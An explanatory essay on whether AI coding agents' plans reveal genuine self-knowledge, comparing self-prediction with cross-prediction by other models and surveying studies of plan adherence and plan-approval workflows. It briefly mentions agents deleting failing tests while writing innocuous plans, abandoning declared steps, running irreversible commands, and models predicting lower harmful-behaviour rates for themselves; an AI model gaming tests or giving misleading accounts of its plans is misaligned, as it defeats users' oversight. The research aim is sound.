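# Cross-prediction baselines: can another model predict an AI agent's steps as well as the agent's own plan?

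## Why a plan that comes true may show no self-knowledge

A cross-prediction baseline is a control for claims about what an AI system knows about itself. It compares how well a model forecasts its own behaviour with how well a different model forecasts that same behaviour. The standard version, from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), used single short answers. The same comparison makes sense for AI agents, which often write a plan before they act. If another model can forecast an agent's steps as well as the agent's own plan does, the plan's accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge.

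### One bug, one plan

An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a text. In programming work, the actions are tool calls, such as opening a file, replacing some lines or running a command. A step is one recorded action with its arguments, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps and results from one run. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) also include thoughts in the trajectory, meaning the short passage of reasoning that the agent writes before each action. A plan is the agent's statement, made before acting, of the steps it will take. Checking a plan mainly requires the actions in the trajectory.

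Suppose a user tells an agent that a function in a Python library returns the wrong value for an empty array. The agent replies that it will reproduce the bug, find the file, edit it and run the tests, and then it does all four.

Real runs do look like this. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, go step by step through one run of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work inside a code repository, with DeepSeek-R1 as the model. The agent opened the faulty file at step 1, wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug at steps 2 and 3, and edited the file at step 4. It spent steps 5 to 7 on a more thorough test, went back at step 8 to handle some corner cases, ran the test again at step 9 and submitted. Apart from the order of the first two items, the four-item list covers everything that happened. (In that run the list came from SWE-agent's own instructions.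 The model did not have to think of it.)

A model that has never seen this agent run would almost certainly give some version of the same steps (reproduce, find, edit, test) if it were shown the bug report and asked how a coding agent would deal with it. These steps are common knowledge, though a user who watches a plan come true like this may well conclude that the agent knew what it was going to do. According to Liu and colleagues, four widely used agent programs (SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, Trae and OpenHands) include a version of the steps in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model reads before any task. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training models for software work, describes the typical workflow as localize, read, edit, test and revise, and notes that human developers work in much the same way. Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions of three coding agents into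 eight categories, including locating the fault, reproducing it, generating a fix and running tests, and only 8.3% of all actions fell outside the scheme.

Binder and colleagues give a simple example. A model may correctly report that the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 would be 6, but this shouldn't count as introspection, because many other models would report the same digit. The four-item plan likewise doesn't show that a coding agent knows itself, because many other models would predict the same steps.

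Liu and colleagues tested whether agents follow the plan only because their instructions contain it. They deleted the plan from SWE-agent's prompt and ran four models on 497 real bug reports. Devstral-small still went through the four phases in order in most runs, with some other activity in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often without reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly just found the file and patched it.

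So a stranger could forecast a good deal of this behaviour without help from the prompt, though not all of it. If an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 had written "I will open the file, edit it and submit, without reproducing the bug first", it would have made a forecast that someone working from the bug report alone would probably have missed. Agents do differ, then, and there is something here for self-knowledge to be about. (Anyone who had read Liu and colleagues could have made the same forecast, which is a complication for the definitions.)

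### What counts as privileged access

Self-prediction is a model's forecast of its own behaviour, and cross-prediction is a different model's forecast of that behaviour. In the agent case, an outside predictor forecasts the steps of a target agent. The predictor can be any other model or even a simple statistical method. Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an equally informed outside predictor lacks.

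Most of the difficulty is in deciding what makes an outsider "equally informed". Binder and colleagues handle this by favoring the outsider. On their definition, a model M1 reports a fact F by introspection if its report is correct and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F. This rules out the training data, and anything a reader could infer from it, as the source of M1's report, but does not specify what the source is.

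One proposed mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model internally runs the computation that would produce the behaviour and bases its answer on the result. This is conceivable for a one-word reply, but it is much harder to see how it would work for an agent whose tenth step may depend on an error message that hasn't appeared yet.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as introspecting only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows the subject the thermometer on waking, and the subject correctly reports a fever. The report is about the subject's own body, but anyone in the room could have made it by reading the thermometer.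 Similarly, if an agent plans from the bug report and general knowledge of debugging, another model with the same information could have written the same plan.

The clause about computation in Song and colleagues' definition matters more for agents than for single answers. An outsider with access to the model can always copy it, let the copy do the whole task and record what it did. That would be an excellent forecast, but it would take as much computation as the task itself. If the agent could write an equally good forecast in a few lines before starting, that could count as privileged under the definition, even though an outsider could in principle have produced one too.

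### Three explanations of the match

For the agent whose plan came true, let A be the plan's score against the steps the agent took, and let B be an outside predictor's score against the same steps. The predictor had the same task description, tools and instructions as the agent but never saw the plan.

The agent may have had privileged access, meaning that whatever in the model was going to produce the steps also shaped the plan. The plan would then contain things an outsider would have no reason to expect, such as that this agent searches by keyword before it reads anything, or that it gives up on reproducing a bug after two attempts. In that case A should be higher than B, and should stay higher when the outside predictor is a more capable model. But an outsider could also predict less accurately simply because it is a different sort of model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large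 Language Models* (2026) relays an argument that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other.

Alternatively, the plan may have been a generic forecast that would be the same for any competent agent with this task. In that case, A and B should be about equal. The plan should also fit other agents' steps on the same bug about as well as it fits the steps of the agent that wrote it, which is easy to check if several agents are available.

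*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of how often models behave in certain ways. It measured twelve models' rates of various behaviours across nine evaluations, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back. Each model saw the exact test questions and forecast its own rates. These forecasts correlated with the measured rates at +0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no match. The models' forecasts for "capable AI agents in general" correlated at +0.28, and the average of the other models' forecasts about themselves correlated at +0.35. These are rates over many situations, while a plan concerns one run, so the result may not carry over to plans. Even so, I would assume that an agent's accurate plan reflects how capable agents generally behave unless there is evidence of self-knowledge.

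The remaining possibility is that the plan caused the actions it predicted. A plan normally stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads each time it picks an action, so it can influence those choices. Similarly, someone who writes a shopping list and then buys what is on it has shown little ability to predict their own shopping. An in-context plan can therefore put A well above B, the same result that privileged access would produce.

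To distinguish steering from privileged access, the experimenter can elicit the plan in a copy of the conversation and score it against a run that never contained it. If the advantage of A over B came entirely from steering, it should disappear. If the agent had privileged access, at least part of the advantage should remain. Showing the plan to the outside predictor would not distinguish the two explanations, because the predictor would catch up under either one. The text would pass on private information as readily as instructions.

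A single plan can mix generic steps with steps that steer the agent. In the bug-fixing plan, "run the tests" is generic. If the agent had also planned to put its test in a file with a particular name, and then used that name, the likely explanation would be that the plan steered the choice. Some of a plan's form comes from the prompt rather than the agent. *what is plan mode* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the prompt behind the planning mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which proposes a workflow in phases, beginning with "Initial Understanding". An outside predictor that reads the same prompt can reproduce the same headings, and one that does not will lose points for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

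On this bug, the comparison cannot show whether the agent has self-knowledge, because the agent's list and the other model's list are both right on all four items. The agent's plan can predict better than the other model only on tasks where competent agents take different steps.

### Approving a plan before it runs

In several products, the user is meant to rely on the agent's plan. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a planning mode in which the agent can read files and ask questions but cannot change anything until the user has reviewed and approved a structured plan. The alternative is to check actions one at a time, as in the manual setting described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, where Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

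A person who approves a generic plan learns roughly what she would have assumed anyway, whether or not the agent is about to do something odd. An agent that is going to fix the bug and an agent that is going to delete the failing test can both write "reproduce, find, edit, test", so the plan is least informative when she has most reason to want it. Average accuracy barely reflects this problem because dangerous steps are rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 355,942 actions from real coding sessions and found that 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. A forecaster that never predicted such a command would be right about 99.7% of the time on that question but useless to her. She can't rely on the agent's record either: *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*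 (2025) shows that even complete observation of a system in one domain may not determine what it will do outside that domain. If agents had privileged access to their own future behavior, it would be most useful in these cases.

A plan that mentions no harmful step is also weak evidence that the agent won't take one. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent, and they warn against treating "I would not" as reassurance. People also miss visible problems. In the user study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some participants did not notice that the agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted with the task's requirements.

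If a plan steers the agent, she may not care why it comes true, because she can change what the agent does next by editing the plan. How much control this gives her depends on how closely agents follow their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) left plans in context without enforcing them. On a set of real bug reports, its three models carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in only 12% to 25% of runs. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had stated. Users notice when agents depart from a plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about failed delegation, classifies 11.5% of the reports as departures from the course of execution the user expected, which could be a plan they had already seen, and only 1.8% as unexpected plans.

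## Self-prediction against cross-prediction on single answers

Most of the evidence for privileged access comes from tasks much smaller than a plan. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict one short answer at a time, often only a single letter of it. They concede that this ability has no practical use yet. But short answers are easy to collect by the thousand, so the researchers could train an outside predictor on as many examples of a model's behaviour as the model itself received.

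### How the forecasts work

One of the prompts is "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". Suppose the model answers "Togo". In a separate conversation with no record of this exchange, the experimenter quotes the prompt and asks the model what the second character of its response would be. The correct prediction is "o".

The question is about a property of the answer because a model could respond to "What would you answer?" by simply answering the prompt. To give the second character, or to report whether a number would be even or whether a choice would favour wealth, it has to work out its own answer and then a fact about it. Binder and colleagues also banned written reasoning before the prediction. A model that could write down "Togo" first would only have to copy the second letter.

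The training questions came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, multiple-choice science questions, dilemmas about wealth, and dilemmas about power. Another six served only for testing, including story sentences, sequences of animals, and exam questions from many subjects. Binder and colleagues note in the preprint that the properties stayed the same in training and testing. For example, a model that had learned to give the second character of a Wikipedia completion might be tested on the second character of an animal's name.

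The experimenters then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on about 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct property. On the held-out datasets, average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for the older GPT-3.5. Some of this rise is unrelated to self-knowledge, because the models had refused about half of the hypothetical questions before training, and each refusal counted as a wrong forecast.

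The scores also need a baseline, because some properties are easy to guess. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a forecaster that always says "even" will score 80%. Binder and colleagues therefore compared each score with that of a forecaster that always gives the model's most common answer for that task and property. The untrained models scored about the same as this forecaster. After training, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but not all.

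### Giving another model the same training

Llama could have reached 48.5% without any privileged access. Thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour teach a lot about Llama to any model that trains on them. To measure how much, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama, with the same number and mix of examples. (The examples came from the Llama that had already gone through self-prediction training, since the training had shifted its behaviour slightly. If anything, this should favour GPT-4o.)

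GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy, about 17 points below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself, although GPT-4o is the more capable model overall. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted them with 36.6%. If one model had simply been the better forecaster, it would have been more accurate on both sets of answers. GPT-4 also predicted itself clearly better than other models did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

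Llama's advantage in predicting itself remains large when GPT-4o gets more examples, so an outsider's need for more examples could explain only part of it. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to about 35% with 10,000, then stayed there up to 30,000. Using 35% instead of the 31.8% in the main comparison reduces Llama's advantage from 17 points to about 13.

The wording of the questions might also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because its training examples addressed it as "you" while the answers described a different model. Replacing "you" with "another model" only raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. Binder and colleagues also considered whether self-prediction training had made the models' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict. They resampled the prompts so that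 the answers were about as varied as before training, and the results held.

Further evidence is that the forecasts carried information about how often a model gives each answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated forecaster of the second character would put 70% on "a". The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they gave no direct information about these frequencies. Even so, on the second character of animal names, self-prediction training cut Llama's average calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. On the ethical questions, however, Llama's error was higher after self-prediction training (25.3 points) than the cross-trained model's (19.5).

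Binder and colleagues' experiments give the outside model less information than their definition of introspection calls for. GPT-4o saw examples of Llama's behaviour but not Llama's training data, and Binder and colleagues assume that the two are roughly equivalent for this purpose. They also acknowledge that one outside model's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that the fact couldn't be derived from the training data.

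### Changing the behaviour after training

The comparison with a second model does not show where a model's forecasts of its own behaviour come from. During training, the model might learn a fixed description of its own habits, somehow richer than an outsider's, and base its forecasts on that. Binder and colleagues tested this by changing a model's behaviour after its self-prediction training.

The experimenters fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. None of these examples contained a hypothetical question. The fine-tuning also shifted GPT-4o's answers to held-out prompts, and the experimenters looked at the ones where the relevant property of the answer had changed. A model with a fixed self-description would keep predicting its old behaviour on those prompts.

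GPT-4o's forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. On the ethical questions, they matched the new behaviour 76.0% of the time and the old 24.0%. Those questions have only two possible answers, so random guesses would have split evenly between old and new. GPT-4 gave similar results. Llama's results were weaker, and when it was asked whether its answer would fall within a given set of options, its forecasts matched the old behaviour 69.6% of the time.

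This is evidence against a fixed self-description, at least for the GPT-4 models. It is only indirect evidence for privileged access, because the experiment had no outside predictor. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way. This is plausible, but they did not test it. When they used more than 1,000 examples to change the behaviour, the models began to lose their ability to predict themselves, though early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help. If agents had the same weakness, a developer could update an agent's behaviour and make its forecasts of that behaviour worse without noticing.

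### Longer answers

The properties in the main evaluation mostly depend on the first few characters or words of an answer. In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues also tried properties that depend on much more of the text. Models had to predict the main character's name in a detective story of about 500 words, the number of words in a reply, or whether a film review would be positive or negative. Most models did no better than the most-common-answer baseline.

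Binder and colleagues left these properties out of the main evaluation because a self-prediction advantage can't appear where a model cannot predict itself at all. That was sensible for their purpose, but the 17-point advantage therefore comes from tasks on which self-prediction was already known to work to some degree, and the excluded tasks are more relevant to plans.

Accuracy falls quickly even within the first three words. These are the scores of three models after self-prediction training:

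| Forecast | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First character | 58.4% | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| Second character | 49.3% | 57.6% | 47.7% |
| Third character | 38.7% | 48.4% | 30.0% |
| First word | 61.6% | 41.6% | 67.3% |
| Second word | 15.1% | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| Third word | 8.6% | 8.0% | 6.1% |

Binder and colleagues suspect that later words are harder to predict because the model has to work out a longer stretch of text internally before it outputs anything. A plan doesn't have to get the exact words right, since "Run the tests" is a correct forecast whichever command the agent types. But asking for less detail doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the models still struggled with the film review, which only called for a choice between positive, negative and neutral.

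Some long outputs may also be unstable. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) filtered out behaviours that shift for no apparent reason when a prompt's wording changes slightly, such as a story's protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna". A hypothetical question adds wording around the original prompt, so a model that tried to work out its story might arrive at a different story from the one it would actually write.

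In the failed task closest to an agent's situation, the model answers a question and then predicts whether it would change its answer if the user objected and asked "Are you sure?". An agent's plan depends on many such reactions, usually to error messages and test results rather than to a sceptical user. GPT-4o scored between 47% and 55% on this task and two other yes-or-no tasks about its own answers, with or without self-prediction training.

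### Similar models can share the advantage

Later work extended the comparison from a model's answers to its internal workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some models to explain themselves and different models to explain the same targets. For self-explanation, the target model stays fixed while a copy of it learns to answer questions about it.

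In one task, the target model is given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer model predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. When the target was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, a copy of Qwen trained as the explainer was exactly right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, scored 58.1% after the same training. When Llama was the target, its trained copy scored 63.8% and Qwen scored 56.7%. Without training, Qwen scored only 8.9% when predicting itself.

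In another task, the experimenters replaced some of the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) with activations from a different prompt, and the explainer had to predict the effect on the output. Explainers did better when they were copies of the model being predicted. On Qwen, Qwen's copy scored 64.0% and Llama scored 54.1%. On Llama, Llama's copy scored 48.6% and Qwen scored 41.7%.

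These results support Binder and colleagues, with a different kind of question and smaller models. The remaining task gives less clear support. It uses features, which are patterns in a model's activations that respond to particular inputs, such as the names of cities. The explainer receives a feature as a list of numbers and describes in words what triggers it. Another language model then rates the description against a reference.

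Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen scored 70.3 on them. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, scored 77.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from the target's own score. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, a version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions scored 57.1, while Gemma itself scored 43.5. Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than Llama-3.1-8B, but its size did not make up for resembling the target less. It scored 63.9 on the smaller model's features, and reached 74.1 only when it started with a trained translation from that model's activations into its own. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's.

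On this task, a close relative of the model shares any advantage the model has in predicting its own answers, as one would expect if the advantage comes from similarity. Binder and colleagues did not include a near-copy of any target among their outside predictors, so similarity could also explain their results.

Li and colleagues also found that the amount of training affects the size of the gap. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Giving the outsider only a few examples therefore tends to make the self-prediction advantage larger. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, however, the outsider stopped improving well before its examples ran out.

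### Models without special training

People who use agents seldom fine-tune them to forecast their own behaviour, so results on unmodified models are a better guide to what a plan might contain. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested unmodified models on Introspect-Bench, a benchmark of 796 items. As in the earlier work, the models had to make each forecast without writing out any reasoning first.

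Two of the benchmark's four tasks ask a model to predict its own output. In one, it predicts a particular word of its upcoming answer, such as the third. In the other, it reads an ethical dilemma with two options and predicts how likely it would be to choose each after reasoning step by step. The remaining two tasks require working back from an output to an input. In one, the model identifies which of several paraphrased questions led to a given response. In the other, it writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the clue task, so it does little to distinguish them.

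Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. Qwen3-235B was considerably worse at predicting itself than the other models were at predicting themselves, but it still predicted itself better than they predicted it.

Naphade and colleagues weakened this result by averaging the outside predictors. Their text describes an average over all the other models, while a caption refers to the best-scoring ones. Averaging can give a model an apparent advantage that it lacks against the strongest outsiders. Suppose a model scores 56% at predicting itself, and of ten outsiders, five score 45% and five score 58%. The outsiders average 51.5%, so the model appears to have a 4.5-point advantage even though half of them predicted it better than it predicted itself.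 Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a single strong outsider can be enough to invalidate a claim of introspection.

Naphade and colleagues also used the dilemmas to compare GPT-5.2's choices after step-by-step reasoning with its forecasts of those choices and with its immediate choices, made without reasoning. The forecasts were much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. This bears on plans because the model could forecast something about a decision it would reach only at the end of a long text, despite the failures on longer answers. However, the decision was between only two options, and this comparison had no outside predictor, so another model might have been just as good at predicting the reasoned choices.

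### Doubts about the advantage

Song, Hu and Mahowald concluded against privileged access to linguistic knowledge in their 2025 paper, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Li and colleagues cite it when describing a dispute over whether apparent introspection is just skill at learning patterns that an outsider could also learn.

Karvonen and colleagues studied forecasts about behaviour that nobody had planted or selected in advance. Their system runs a model on many prompts, mostly from real user conversations, looks for surprising responses, and edits the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. This result gives the correct answer to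 a forecasting question about whether renaming the parameters would change the model's response.

Outside predictors, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, first answered such questions with access to the original conversation. Some also had tools for reading the target model's activations, which should have helped if information inside a model makes its behaviour easier to forecast. None of the three tools improved the forecasts for either of two target models, and the result was the same with predictors from two other companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as the cause of the other. These results show that looking inside a model with current tools gives an outsider no easy advantage, though a model may still be able to use its own activations.

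Karvonen and colleagues then trained target models to answer the same sort of question about their own responses. The models improved substantially, even on investigations and prompt sources not covered in training. But another model trained on the same outcomes might improve as much, so improvement over an untrained model doesn't establish a self-prediction advantage. Karvonen and colleagues describe the task as self-explanation without implying that the models use introspection or privileged access.

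Karvonen and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about Li and colleagues' 25-point gap in the hint task. In that task, the experimenter plants one known cue and watches for one known effect, and a method that works there may not work elsewhere. As evidence, they cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which a training method gained 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions. An agent's decisions usually have less obvious causes than a planted hint such as "Hint: A".

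### From one answer to a plan

These results make it reasonable to look for privileged access in agents, but they are a poor guide to how much to expect. The clearest advantages appeared after training on thousands of examples. Without training, GPT-4o scored only slightly above the most-common-answer baseline and the other models did not beat it, which fits the weak self-forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar later measured.

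A plan also covers many steps. If a forecaster had a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the rest, it would get ten in a row right about 35% of the time. Real steps depend on one another, and one early surprise can make the rest of a plan irrelevant. For example, an agent that expected to reproduce a bug and couldn't may read documentation instead of editing code.

An agent's environment can surprise it, which doesn't happen in the single-answer tasks. Binder and colleagues point out that in their experiments the prompt fully determines what the model does. An agent has no privileged access to the result of a test, so to predict what it will do after the test, it has to predict both how the code will behave and how it will react to the result. A more capable model could be better at predicting the code's behavior, which could hide a real advantage the agent has in predicting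 its own reactions.

The ban on written reasoning matters in the other direction, because an agent can reason in writing before it commits to a plan. It could write down its first step, imagine a likely result, and continue from there, instead of working out a long sequence internally. That might avoid the problem that Binder and colleagues suspect causes the failures on longer answers. An outside predictor can reason in writing too, but its draft shows what it would do itself, while the agent's draft comes from the same model that will later choose the steps.

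## Eliciting the plan so that it is a forecast

If an agent's plan stays in the conversation, it can steer the agent, so scoring the plan as a forecast partly measures how well the agent follows instructions. Having the model write the plan in a separate copy of the conversation prevents this.

### Inside the run or outside it

To get an in-context plan, the experimenter gives the agent its task, asks for a plan, leaves the plan in the conversation and lets the agent start work. Planning modes in commercial products work in much the same way.

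The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe describes a similar situation in *Intention* (1957). A doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The patient learns what is about to happen, and the nurse receives an order. The doctor's statement will very probably come true, but that isn't evidence that he is good at predicting what nurses will do. An in-context plan also has two readers, since it informs the user and instructs the agent.

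To get a separate-branch plan, the experimenter gives the agent its instructions, tools and task, then copies the conversation just before the first action. In the copy, the experimenter asks which steps the agent will take and saves the answer. The original conversation then continues without the question or the answer, and the experimenter scores the plan against the steps the agent takes there. Since an agent may take different steps each time it runs, it is better to continue the original several times than once.

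The question in the copy should say that the agent will work without a plan. Otherwise, a model that has just written a plan may assume that the run it is forecasting will use it. Agents behave differently without a plan, as the DeepSeek models did when Liu and colleagues deleted SWE-agent's.

*Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate branch to guess an agent's next tool call and send it early, because agents spend a lot of time waiting for search engines and databases. Each time the agent is about to make a call, a controller adds a short fixed text to the conversation so far, and a model completes it with one guess. The controller then returns to the conversation without the added text, and the agent reasons and chooses as usual. A guess counts as a hit only if the tool's name and all of its arguments match the agent's call. The procedure works well, but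 each guess covers a single step and draws on all the earlier results, which aren't available when a plan is written before the first action.

Running both versions shows how much the plan's placement matters. Suppose an in-context plan matches 70% of the agent's steps, a separate-branch plan matches 55%, and another model's forecast of the run without a plan matches 50%. The agent's advantage over the other model is 20 points when it can read its plan during the run, but only 5 points when it can't. The 15-point difference may not all come from the agent following its plan. Having a plan may also make the agent behave more regularly, which would make it easier for any model to predict. The outside predictor should therefore also forecast the run with the plan, without seeing the plan.

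### How closely agents follow plans

If agents ignored their plans, an in-context plan would forecast their steps almost as well as a separate-branch plan. The largest set of measurements on plans that agents wrote themselves comes from Oota and colleagues. In their basic condition, a model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan and then worked through an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context. A rule-based checker counted the plan as followed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between.

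The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the plan, as a range over three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B).

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% |
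| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on bug reports. They also report higher figures for WebArena in their discussion (65.6–69.1%, with shorter plans) than in their table, so the WebArena row is less certain than the others.

Some of the fall as plans get longer is unavoidable, because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would keep 33% to 41% of plans with four or five steps, and 21% to 26% of plans with six or seven. The fall on ALFWorld is steeper, perhaps because longer plans tend to be for harder tasks. A comparison between two sets of plans is only fair if the plans are about equally long.

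The checker is also rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35, so people often disagree about whether an agent has followed a plan. The rules for matching plan items to steps therefore need as much attention as eliciting the plan.

A plan could make each of its steps more likely and still fail this all-or-nothing test most of the time, so these low percentages don't show that plans hardly steer agents. Measuring steering requires runs of the same agent on the same tasks without the plan. Oota and colleagues made such runs as a baseline for task success. Scoring the declared plans against those runs would come close to a separate-branch test, but in their main results they score the plans only against runs that contained them.

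Liu and colleagues' study is more informative about steering because they varied the plan and held the tasks fixed. Its 21,120 SWE-agent runs cover eight settings: the standard four-phase plan, no plan, and versions with a phase missing, a phase added, the order changed or the plan repeated. SWE-agent's developers or the researchers wrote these plans, not the agents. Each run's compliance score combines the share of planned phases that appear, the share that appear in the right order, and a penalty for phases outside the plan.

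GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. The omission apparently made the models less likely to take that step. A plan in the agent's context can therefore be a more accurate forecast partly because it makes the agent less likely to take steps it omits, as well as more likely to take those it names.

Plans that went against a model's habits had less influence. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan so that reproducing the bug came after patching it, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from finding the file to patching it, as the new plan required, but it usually did that without a plan too. Agents with no plan fell back on workflows they had learned in training, so a high compliance score may mean only that the plan matches the agent's habits.

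Repeating the plan in the conversation every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance but made little difference to the other three models' scores. The reminders contained no new information about the task or about DeepSeek-V3 itself. If a plan becomes more accurate because the agent has recently reread it, the improvement is not evidence of foresight.

### Giving the agent another model's plan

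A third arm of the experiment tests this point directly. Another model receives the same task, instructions and tool list as the agent and writes a plan. The experimenter puts this plan where the agent's own would have gone, in the same format and without saying who wrote it, and measures how much of it the agent carries out.

If the agent carries out 60% of the items in its own plans and also 60% of the items in the other model's plans, its adherence to its own plans is not evidence of self-knowledge.

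Suppose the agent's own plans match 60% of its steps when it has read them, and another model's plans match 40%. There are at least two possible explanations. The agent's own plans may have been closer to what it was going to do anyway, or it may follow them more readily for some other reason, such as familiar wording. Runs in which the agent sees no plan can help distinguish these explanations. If its own plans match 50% of the steps in those runs and the other model's plans match 30%, the 20-point difference exists even when neither plan can influence the agent. If both match 35%, the difference appears only when the agent reads the plans.

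The closest existing experiment is by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*. They kept the coding agent and its software fixed and changed only the source of the plan. The agent either had no plan, wrote its own repair plan of at most eight steps, or received a plan from a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 4.5. When the agent wrote its own plan, a second message asked it to follow that plan. In an earlier check, two agents fixed about 2 percentage points more of the bugs when they wrote their own plans. Thangarajah and colleagues report that changing the source of the plan produced gains larger than the losses they saw when they moved trained models to unfamiliar agent software.

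These gains suggest that agents use plans they didn't write. However, the experiment measured whether agents fixed bugs, and an agent can fix a bug after abandoning the plan or follow a bad plan and fail. To find out how well the plans predict agents' steps, someone would have to score the steps in the same kind of runs.

A stronger planner also makes the arm harder to interpret. If its plan names the right file and the agent's own plan names the wrong one, the agent will probably abandon its own plan more often, regardless of how well it can predict its own behavior. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) raises a similar problem, that when one model borrows another's reasoning, success depends on both the quality of the reasoning and the ability of the borrowing model. It would be better to use a planner about as capable as the agent, or several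 planners of different abilities.

More direct evidence shows that text from a different situation can determine a model's next action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, moving through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision where it had made a different move, and forced the model to choose. On average, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, and gave the move it had originally made from that prompt only 13% to 17%.

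A single sentence could have a similar effect. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where its first choice had a probability below 70%. It still switched 62.5% of the time when its first choice had a probability of 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

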